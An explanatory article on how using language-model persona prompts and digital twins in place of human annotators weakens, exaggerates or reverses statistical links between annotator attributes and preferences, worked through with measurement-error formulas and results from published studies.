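# Correcting weakened links between annotator attributes and preferences when AI-simulated judgments replace human ones

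## Simulated judges, annotator attributes and the links between them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human preferences. They pay annotators to compare or rate AI responses, then train the model towards the responses the annotators favour. Annotators disagree, and some of the disagreement is related to characteristics such as their age, politics, country or values. An attribute–preference link is a statistical association between one of these characteristics and what annotators prefer.

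Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers and developers increasingly ask a language model to judge as a particular kind of person would, and use this simulated judgment in place of that person's. If older people prefer one response more often than younger people do, will simulated older and younger people differ by the same amount? If not, can a statistical correction recover the human difference?

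### Preference data and reward models

Preference data mostly come as comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is practical because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Other projects collect ratings, such as how strongly an annotator agrees, on a five-point scale, that a response is helpful. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) want developers to collect both, because a choice alone hides finer differences of opinion and tends to favour assertive responses.

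The comparisons train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties the scores to the choices:

P(first response preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. The chance that an annotator picks the first response depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. It is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as r₁ − r₂ increases. Developers train a reward model to give the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

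Suppose 500 older and 500 younger annotators compare two responses to one prompt. Response A is preferred by 60% of the older annotators and 40% of the younger ones, so the human gap is 20 percentage points. Exactly half of the 1,000 choices favour response A, so a reward model trained on all of them learns a score difference of zero, which describes neither group. Trained on the older annotators alone, it would learn a difference of about +0.41 in favour of response A (σ(0.41) is roughly 0.6), and on the younger alone about −0.41.

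The formula assumes that all annotators share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the reward model and leave the chatbot poorly matched to the people it should serve. They also point out, as many technical papers do not, that someone has to decide whether the model should estimate the average preference, each subgroup's, each individual's or some compromise. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add that annotators seldom make that decision. Their labels supply the "human preferences", but project managers and clients often choose which values take priority.

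### Three ways to measure a link

Write A for the attribute, 1 for an older annotator and 0 for a younger one. Write Y for the preference, 1 for someone who chooses response A and 0 for someone who doesn't. (The letter A also names one of the responses, but only ever in the phrase "response A".)

The gap between groups is the plainest measure: 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points.

The slope, β, comes from a regression, which fits a line of the form Y = α + βA + remainder. It is the average change in Y when A goes up by one unit. With two groups coded 0 and 1, the slope is the gap between them, 0.20. If A were age in years, the slope would be the change per year. Assuming a straight line, a gap of 20 points between people aged 25 and people aged 65 would be a slope of half a point per year.

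The correlation measures how closely A and Y go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals the slope multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of A and divided by the spread of Y. Both spreads are 0.5 in the running example, so the correlation is also 0.20, but it matches the slope only because of the even split. If only a fifth of the annotators were older, the gap and the slope would stay at 0.20 but the correlation would fall to about 0.16, even though no one's preferences had changed.

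The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in choices associated with age, which here is only 4%. With a 20-point gap, someone who knows an annotator's age group can guess the choice correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is fairly typical, since attributes explain little of the variance in most annotation tasks. None of these measures shows that age causes the preference.

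How good the estimate needs to be depends on how the link will be used. A social scientist may want to describe the link, in which case its size is the finding. A developer may want separate reward models for older and younger users, which requires knowing which response each group prefers for each prompt. A third use is to check whether annotators represent the population. Suppose the population is half older and half younger, but only 20% of a company's annotators are older. The company would find that 44% prefer response A when the population figure is 50%. If it recorded each annotator's age, it can reweight the two groups to recover the 50% figure. If the groups had the same preferences, the shortage of older annotators wouldn't have skewed the result. Xu and colleagues recommend recording annotators' attributes for this kind of correction, and complain that developers of the major models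 have virtually stopped reporting who their annotators are.

### Human preferences with attributes attached

Checking any of this requires data on both people's preferences and their attributes. The best-known example is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and collected at the end of 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and of residence, and their values in their own words. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots, some on any topic they liked, others on their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100,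 which participants did not see. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a pseudonymous participant. Analysts can turn the ratings into comparisons by checking which response scored higher.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that the top ten changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. In a further experiment, different panels each picked one model for everybody. Panels from a single group, such as men only, tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared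 alongside three others.

PRISM participants chose their own topics, which makes links between their attributes and preferences harder to study. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, so differences in ratings between age groups may partly reflect what they asked. Kirk and colleagues looked for near-identical questions from different people ("Does God exist?" came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants) and found that individuals' preferences still diverged. The sample also leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

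A link can also disappear when the candidate responses are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, religious and irreligious annotators can't show this difference, and religion will look irrelevant. To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among AI-generated replies hand-curated to cover contrasting values. People's choices varied widely in every country. The English answers of 21 language models covered only 41% of the human preferences, nearly all of them on the secular and self-expressive side.

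Asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" widened the range of replies considerably. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset much larger than PRISM, with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

### How far groups of people differ

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025) reports a study with a cleaner design than PRISM for measuring the size of the differences between groups. In it, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. All the responses came from one shared pool of 1,761 prompt–response pairs about gender, so no group could choose its own topics. A regression then estimated the effect of each attribute while holding the others fixed.

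The study's headline figures are easy to misread. Its finding that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did is based on an odds ratio of 0.82. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The table gives every statistically significant effect. Its last column, added here, is calculated from the odds ratios to make them comparable with a gap in percentage points.

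| Quality rated | Groups compared | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agree, share of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | men, women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | men, women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitivity | conservatives, liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | conservatives, liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black, White | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Black, White | 1.44 | 59% |
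| Helpfulness | aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

These are gaps of roughly 5 to 13 points. The running example has an odds ratio of 2.25, which is larger than any in the table. Its 20-point gap keeps the arithmetic easy but should not be taken as a typical human difference. Most comparisons between groups showed no detectable difference. Of the 70 regression coefficients tested, seven were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed with one another, with agreement on toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

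Even modest differences between groups' ratings affected the models trained on them. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on one group's ratings at a time. Training on women's ratings rather than men's lowered the toxicity score of the models' answers by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049.

### Persona prompts and digital twins

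All of these projects had to recruit and pay people. Many developers already let a language model choose between the two responses instead, which Liu and colleagues describe as replacing a human probability of preferring one response with an AI's. An ordinary AI judge has no age or politics, so its choices can't contain a link between attributes and preferences unless someone supplies the attribute.

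A persona prompt tells the model which attributes to assume before it judges. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers worded these prompts in 47 papers. Some prompts address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some stage a short interview in which the persona states her gender and ethnicity. The attribute may appear as an ordinary description, as a form-like entry ("a person of gender female") or be implied by a name such as "Ms. Garcia". When the team tested the nine combinations on five openly available models, the wording changed the results. Interviews and names brought survey answers closer to those of real people and produced fewer stereotypes. Simulated judgments of older annotators, for example, are therefore not a single well-defined dataset, because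 wording the same attribute differently can produce different judgments.

To create a digital twin, researchers give a model one real person's earlier answers and ask it to respond to new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation", since no set of answers captures a whole person. Still, the sets can be large. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic choices, in four rounds that took about two and a half hours in total. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers put one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into each twin's prompt. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes over 1,000 simulations of real people based on two-hour spoken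 interviews as well as surveys.

A twin is easy to check because the real person can answer the new question too. The last round of Twin-2K-500 repeated 88 earlier questions, and people's second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of about 82%. Toubia and colleagues use that figure as the benchmark for a twin, since a model can't reasonably be expected to predict people's answers better than people repeat them.

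The two techniques overlap. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) prompts a small Llama model to role-play a person, giving it the person's gender, age, politics, religion, education and income, along with any previous answers. An attribute stands out less when the prompt contains more about the person. Age may be the only detail about the annotator in a bare persona prompt, but it is one answer among hundreds in a twin's prompt.

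Either technique can replace the 1,000 annotators in the running example. A developer could show the same two responses to a model 500 times with an older persona and 500 times with a younger one, or once to each of 1,000 twins. The developer would then regress the simulated judgments, Ŷ, on A, as with the human judgments, Y. The resulting slope can be smaller than, larger than or equal to the human slope of 0.20.

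## How errors in simulated judgments change an estimated link

The kind of mistakes the model makes determines whether the simulated slope is too small, too large or about right. A single simulated judgment is Ŷ = Y + e, where e is its error. The simplest kind of error, classical error, averages zero and is unrelated to the true preference, the annotator's age or anything else in the analysis, like the error of a bathroom scale that randomly reads a little high or low.

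Classical error in a predictor usually makes its estimated association with the outcome smaller than expected, which Hausman (2001) calls the "iron law of econometrics" in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*. In a regression of simulated judgments on age, however, the noisy variable is the outcome. The predictor has no noise because the developer sets the persona's age in the prompt.

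### The same noise on either side of a regression

In the predictor case, suppose a developer wants to know whether people who rate a chatbot's answers highly go on to use it more. The true ratings have a variance of 1, and each extra unit of rating goes with one extra hour of use a week, so the true slope is 1. The developer has only simulated ratings, which contain classical error with a variance of 0.5.

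A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the predictor. Random noise doesn't move with hours of use, so the covariance stays at 1. The noise does add to the variance of the ratings, which rises to 1.5, and the slope falls to 1/1.5, or 0.67. In general:

estimated slope = true slope × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e))

The fraction is the reliability, the share of the variance in the simulated ratings that isn't random error, which here is two-thirds. Some of the highest ratings are high only because of random error, and the people with those ratings use the chatbot less than the ratings suggest.

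Now make the same ratings the outcome and age the predictor:

slope of Ŷ on A = Cov(A, Y + e) / Var(A) = β + Cov(A, e) / Var(A)

Classical error is unrelated to age, so the last term is zero and the slope is β, on average. The random errors cancel out within each age group, so they don't bias either group's average. However, as Hausman notes, they make the estimate less precise. With a reliability of two-thirds, the developer needs about 50% more judgments to estimate the gap equally well.

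The correlation does shrink, because its formula divides by the spread of Ŷ, which noise has widened. It is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, which is 0.82 here, so a human correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.16. Two analysts with the same simulated ratings could therefore disagree about whether simulation had weakened the link, if one compared group averages and the other compared correlations.

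Collecting more simulated judgments restores the precision lost to noise when the noisy variable is the outcome. When it is the predictor, the estimate remains wrong, at 0.67, and a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in it. This holds even for a sample of 500,000, which is cheap to collect with simulated judgments. *Reflection on modern methods* (Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the idea that large samples compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths in epidemiology.

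The formula β + Cov(A, e) / Var(A) holds for any error, classical or not. With two groups, its last term is the average error among older annotators minus the average error among younger ones. The gap between the groups does not change if the model overstates both groups' support for response A by 10 points, but it changes by 10 points if the model overstates only one group's support by that amount.

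### Random flips in yes-or-no choices

Errors in a simulated choice between two responses can't be classical, meaning unrelated to the person's actual choice. If the person prefers response A (Y = 1), an error can only lower the value, and if they prefer the other response (Y = 0), it can only raise it. The errors are therefore negatively correlated with the actual choices, and the group with more 1s has more choices that can be wrongly simulated as 0.

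Write α₀ for the chance that the model picks response A for someone who prefers the other response, and α₁ for the chance of the opposite mistake. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, analysed outcomes of this type. The share of simulated choices that favour response A is

P(Ŷ = 1) = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) × P(Y = 1)

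If the two error rates are the same for both age groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's cancels α₀ and leaves the original gap multiplied by 1 − α₀ − α₁. If the model flips 15% of choices in each direction, support for response A falls from 60% to 57% among older annotators and rises from 40% to 43% among younger ones, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The correlation drops from 0.20 to 0.14 and the odds ratio from 2.25 to 1.76.

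Only the sum of the two error rates matters for the gap. A model that misses 30% of the people who prefer response A, and makes no other errors, also produces a gap of 14 points (42% against 28%), although it lowers recorded support for response A from 50% to 35%. The gap disappears if the rates add up to 1 and changes sign if they add up to more. Hausman considers a sum below 1 a fairly weak requirement, since it means only that the recorded choices are, on average, still informative about the real ones.

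### Mean-reverting error and best guesses

Ratings can shrink in a similar way. Imagine a model that rarely uses the ends of a 100-point scale, giving 80 where a person would give 95 and 35 where a person would give 20. This is mean-reverting error:

Ŷ = c + λY + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

The slope on age becomes λβ. Random flips follow the same equation, with λ = 1 − α₀ − α₁. If older people's ratings average 70, younger people's average 50 and λ is 0.6, the simulated gap is 12 points rather than 20. When there is no extra noise, the correlation doesn't change, because the gap and the overall spread shrink together. Simulated ratings can therefore correlate well with human ratings even when the gap is the wrong size.

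People make errors like this when they report their earnings. Bound, Brown and colleagues matched survey answers from the late 1970s to Social Security records and found that the errors were negatively related to true earnings. Bound and Krueger found the same in reports covering two years, and estimated that signal made up 82% of the variance for men and 92% for women. Bound and colleagues point out that this negative relation, called mean reversion, reduces the usual bias when reported earnings are a predictor but introduces bias when they are the outcome.

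One explanation is that people who aren't sure of the answer give their best guess. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, analysed the case where every report is the best possible prediction from the respondent's information. These predictions vary less than the true values because respondents with little information guess near the average. The errors are unrelated to the reported values but necessarily related to the true ones. This reverses the classical results, so the estimated slope is unbiased when the reports are the predictor and generally biased towards zero when they are the outcome.

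A language model asked to judge for someone it knows little about is arguably more like the survey respondents Hyslop and Imbens had in mind than like a bathroom scale. However, the model's guess may not be the best one available.

### Attributes missing from the prompt

A model's best guesses can preserve the link between age and preference. If the prompt gives the annotator's age and the model predicts well, its average guess for older people matches their true average, and the same holds for younger people, so the estimated slope for age is correct.

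If the prompt leaves age out, the simulated judgments can reflect it only through attributes correlated with age. Suppose 70% of older annotators and 30% of younger ones are conservative, while 60% of conservatives and 40% of everyone else prefer response A. A model that is given only each person's politics, and picks response A at exactly those rates, will pick it for 54% of older annotators and 46% of younger ones. Its rates by politics are correct, but only 8 of the 20 points remain. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) describes errors that similarly remove signal from a variable instead of adding noise, and shows that such errors in an outcome can cause attenuation and reduce the outcome's variance.

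Leaving out age should weaken its estimated link to preferences less with a digital twin, because the person's hundreds of other answers probably capture more of that link than politics alone does.

At the opposite extreme, the prompt contains only the annotator's age. Suppose the model returns a probability instead of a choice, and gives 0.6 for every older annotator and 0.4 for every younger one. Epidemiologists would call this Berkson error. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* explains that it arises when researchers assign a group's average exposure, such as its mean radiation dose, to every member, although the members' true exposures vary around it. Berkson error causes little or no bias when the assigned values are a predictor. When they are the outcome, as they are here, the age gap stays at exactly 20 points, provided the averages are assigned by age group.

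The correlation, however, rises from 0.20 to 1. Age explains 4% of the variance in the human choices and all of the variance in the simulated ones, because the simulation gives everyone of the same age the same number.

Even a partial loss of variation within groups can mislead. Suppose age accounts for 4% of the variance in human ratings and disagreement within age groups accounts for the other 96%. If simulated people of the same age differ from one another by only half as much, the variance within groups falls to a quarter, from 96 to 24. Age then accounts for 4/28 of the total variance, or 14%, and the correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The gap between the age groups' average ratings hasn't changed, but an effect size that divides this gap by the standard deviation within groups has doubled.

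In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) cite six comparisons in which language models' answers varied less than people's. They warn that this reduced variation affects standardised effect sizes and significance tests, which behavioural scientists rely on heavily.

### When the model gives each group's most common answer

Models that return choices can lose all variation within groups. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and developers often set it to return the most probable one every time so that the results are reproducible. Suppose the model correctly assigns response A a probability of 60% with an older persona and 40% with a younger one. It will then pick response A for all 500 older annotators and none of the 500 younger ones, which widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100.

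For another pair of responses, 80% of older people and 60% of younger people might prefer response A. The human gap is again 20 points, but most people in both groups prefer A, so the model picks A for everyone and the gap disappears. The same model with the same setting can therefore exaggerate a link or erase it, depending only on whether the two groups' percentages are on opposite sides of 50%.

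Averaging over many prompts can hide errors in the simulated gaps. If one prompt in five splits 60/40 and the other four split 80/60, the simulated gaps average 20 points, which matches the human figure even though the gap is wrong for every prompt. That average might be good enough for a general description of how age groups differ, but it would be useless to a developer who needs to know which response each group prefers.

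Choosing a simulated judge by its accuracy on individuals favors one that exaggerates the gap between groups. In the 60/40 case, a judge that always gives the group's most common answer matches the individual's real choice 60% of the time but widens the gap from 20 points to 100. A judge that draws answers at random in the right proportions reproduces the gap but matches the individual only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

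Sampling answers at random, or recording the probabilities themselves, avoids this particular distortion. Neither helps if the probabilities are wrong to begin with.

### Errors that differ between groups

A model may also be more generous on behalf of one group than another. This is differential error, since its size or direction depends on another variable in the analysis, here the annotator's group. Hullman and colleagues work through an example in which a researcher regresses simulated donations on political affiliation. In the notation used here, the model overstates Y by δ/2 on average when A = 1 and understates it by δ/2 when A = 0. The groups are the same size, so the average error is zero. The change in the slope is Cov(A, e) / Var(A), and the two parts are

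Cov(A, e) = ½ × δ/2 − ½ × 0 = δ/4

Var(A) = ½ × ½ = ¼

Dividing one by the other gives δ, and the estimated slope is β + δ. If the model overstates older people's support for response A by 5 points and understates younger people's by 5, the gap rises from 20 points to 30. If it instead understates older people's support and overstates younger people's by 5 points each, the gap falls to 10. If those reversed errors grow to 15 points each, younger people appear to like response A more than older people do. Overall support stays at 50% in all three cases, so checking the total against human data would not reveal the errors.

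Hullman and colleagues also mention a reason to expect errors like these. When a persona prompt assigns a model a demographic identity, the model's answers tend to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what members say themselves. If outsiders exaggerate how distinctive the group is, the model's answers will too.

High annotator accuracy does little to prevent errors in an estimated link. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of a new antibiotic in which AI annotators read 10,000 patients' notes and recorded whether each mentioned an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect was a change of 1.0 in the log odds. One of the three annotators made frequent but random mistakes. The other two made fewer mistakes, but theirs were mostly missed reactions in one group of patients.

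| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among patients on the new drug, 1% among the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among patients on the new drug, 30% among the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second and third annotators are almost equally accurate, but the second makes the drug look much safer than it is and the third makes it look more dangerous. The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. These error rates are invented, so the simulation shows that such results are possible but not how common they are.

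Yang and Wang then repeated the analysis of two published studies, replacing the human labels with labels from eight language models. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme involving 5,494 young American schoolchildren. The estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with human graders and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with AI graders. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) produced only a modest estimate, while the largest AI estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

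The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad. The human labels showed that it does, by about 0.24 on a probability scale. Labels from some models led to the same conclusion, but labels from two of the eight led to the opposite one. Those two models' errors evidently depended on whether the news was good or bad.

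The models in both studies labelled texts rather than imitating people, so the results don't show how persona prompts behave. But the same arithmetic applies, with the literacy programme or the type of news replacing age. Mean-reverting error in the AI graders' scores could explain why all eight effects in the first study were smaller than the human one. It could not explain the reversed results in the second study, because multiplying a link by a factor between 0 and 1 never changes its sign.

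### Epidemiology's rule and its exceptions

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about when errors weaken a link, usually between an exposure, such as smoking, and a disease. Their rule of thumb is that nondifferential misclassification biases an association towards zero. Misclassification of an outcome is nondifferential if the chance of a mistake, given the true outcome, is the same for exposed and unexposed people. In the running example, it is nondifferential if α₀ and α₁ are the same for older and younger annotators.

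*Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food-safety agency (EFSA), states that nondifferential error in measuring an exposure weakens the estimated link, "with some exceptions". *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* applies the same rule to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient responded to treatment, which are closer to an annotator's choice. But *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls it a "common misconception" that nondifferential error always weakens the link.

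One exception, mentioned earlier, is that random error in a continuous outcome, such as a rating, does not bias the slope. Another is more worrying for simulated judgments: error rates must be very similar across groups to guarantee bias towards zero. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which misclassification is approximately nondifferential but this bias towards zero is not guaranteed.

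In the running example, suppose instead that the model wrongly flips 5% of the older annotators who prefer response A and 15% of those who don't, and that the two rates are swapped for younger annotators. The simulated shares are then 63% and 37%, a gap of 26 points. This model is 91% accurate in both age groups, higher than the 85% of the model with purely random flips, but it exaggerates the link instead of weakening it. Checking that accuracy is equal across groups would not catch the problem, so the developer would have to compare the rate of each kind of mistake across groups.

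Errors in two variables can also be related to each other. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of exposures and illnesses that people report in the same questionnaire. Something similar could happen if a developer uses the same model to infer annotators' politics and to judge on their behalf. If the model mistakes someone for a conservative, it may also simulate a stereotypically conservative judgment for them, creating a link that doesn't exist among people.

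Van Smeden and colleagues add that error in a control variable can make an estimate too high or too low. For the developer who used simulated ratings to predict hours of use, suppose that older people's true ratings are 0.4 higher on average but that age has no other effect on use. If the developer includes both age and the simulated ratings in the regression, the noisy ratings account for only part of the effect of preference. The regression attributes some of the rest to age, so being older appears to add about 0.14 hours a week.

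The rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study. A single small sample can overstate a link by chance even when the errors tend to weaken it, and analysts who report only statistically significant results tend to select these overestimates.

The table shows how the main types of error change a human gap of 20 points and a human correlation of 0.20. Except in the first row, the simulated judgment is the outcome and age is the predictor.

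| Type of error | Effect on the slope | A 20-point gap becomes | Effect on the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, Ŷ as a predictor | shrinks by the reliability (1 becomes 0.67) | does not apply | shrinks by the square root of the reliability |
| Classical, Ŷ as the outcome | none | 20 | shrinks by the square root of the reliability (0.20 becomes 0.16) |
| Random flips, 15% each way | shrinks by 1 − α₀ − α₁ | 14 | falls to 0.14 |
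| Mean-reverting, λ = 0.6, no added noise | shrinks by λ | 12 | none |
| Age missing from the prompt, politics included | keeps only the part that politics carries | 8 | falls to 0.08 if the model returns choices |
| Group average given to every member (Berkson) | none | 20 | rises to 1 |
| Half the human spread within groups | none | 20 | rises to 0.38 |
| Most common answer, groups split 60/40 | exaggerated | 100 | rises to 1 |
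| Most common answer, groups split 80/60 | erased | 0 | undefined, as every choice is the same |
| Differential, ±5 points by group | rises or falls by δ | 30 or 10 | rises to 0.30 or falls to 0.10 |

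## What simulated survey respondents and digital twins do to these links

Attributes named in a prompt usually predict simulated survey answers more strongly than they predict real ones, especially when the attribute is a person's politics or values. Some other links weaken, disappear or reverse. But even where the links are stronger, the simulated answers agree only weakly with those of the individuals being simulated. Most of these comparisons use opinion surveys, so Y is an attitude rather than a choice between two AI responses.

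### Personas with a short list of attributes

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave language models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), with respondents in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

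To measure a link, they used η² (eta-squared), the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. Their index subtracts the human share from the model's:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

A positive value means over-determination. In the running example, where the human η² is 0.04, a model that gave everyone the most common answer in their age group would have an η² of 1 and an index of 0.96.

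The median index was positive for every model on both surveys. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among Americans and up to 67% among the models' answers. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, but someone who relied on the simulation would conclude that trust in banks is a partisan issue.

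Because η² also rises when simulated people within a group vary too little, Chen and colleagues compared the groups directly. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. For example, the gap between education levels on whether the government should do more to provide for everyone was less than 5 percentage points among real people but 74 among simulated people.

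Some of this inflation may be noise. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the simulated ones come from about 100 respondents per question. In a sample of 100, an attribute with seven categories will appear to explain about 6% of the variation even if it explains none, and the gap between the highest and lowest of seven small groups will tend to look too large. Excluding one set of mostly unusable outputs, the median index ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, so chance could account for a good part of the typical exaggeration, though it can't plausibly account for 67% or for a gap of 74 points.

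The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the model to predict one specific person's answer, which encourages it to give the group's most common answer. In a second version, the model instead gave a probability for each option. This brought the overall spread of answers much closer to the human one and lowered Llama 70B's median index on the WVS from 0.14 to 0.05. But Sonnet's median stayed at about 0.10 on the WVS and rose slightly on the GSS.

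The exaggerated links did not help the models predict individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The table was right 59% of the time on the GSS, matching the best model. On the WVS it was right about 39% of the time, while the models were right 17–28% of the time.

### Digital twins and the people they imitate

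A twin's prompt contains far more about the person, which ought to help. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They put the same questions to each person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1, and to versions of the model that had less information. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the model's, as a fraction of the scale.

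| Source of the simulated answer | Average correlation with the human answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.001 | 0.629 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.080 | 0.734 |
| Model with 14 demographic details | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| Full twin, with over 500 earlier answers | 0.197 | 0.748 |

With a correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in the human ones. The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation but did not detectably improve the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point on average, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

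The twins' answers were closer to the demographics-only personas' answers (an average distance of 0.132 of the scale) than to the real people's (0.252). Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't measure how strongly any attribute predicts the answers. Twins and demographics-only personas could also resemble each other because both stay close to the model's default answer.

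The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which is a warning of differential error.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found similarly weak agreement between twins and humans when using other models. They ran the original Twin-2K-500 tasks on six models, namely DeepSeek V3-0324, V3.1 and V4-Flash, Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Average accuracy was 68–72%, but most correlations between twins' and humans' answers were below 0.30 when calculated across people for each task. On about half of the tasks, the twins did no better than random answers might. Correlations across questions within one person were much higher, but these are easier to achieve because a model can do so partly by giving high ratings to the items that most people rate highly.

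Zhang and Ma also regressed each twin's error (its answer minus the human answer) on the human answer. The slope was negative on every task, so twins tended to answer too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones. Mean-reverting error produces this pattern. If Ŷ = c + λY + noise, the slope is λ − 1, whereas classical error would give a slope of zero.

### Strong links to groups, weak agreement with individuals

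Mean-reverting error would normally weaken a link, and for twins the effect should be severe. The factor λ equals the correlation between twin and human multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a median ratio of 0.58 for Twin-2K-500. With a correlation of 0.20, λ would be about 0.12, and a human gap of 20 points would shrink to just over 2 points.

That calculation assumes that the rest of the error is unrelated to the attribute. But the prompt includes the attribute, and the model can base its answer on it directly, so the errors differ between groups and the gap can grow instead of shrinking.

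The two kinds of agreement can differ widely. In the running example, a model that always gives each age group's most common answer makes age appear to determine people's choices. Yet the model's choices correlate at only 0.20 with those of the real individuals, because age predicts real people's choices no better than that.

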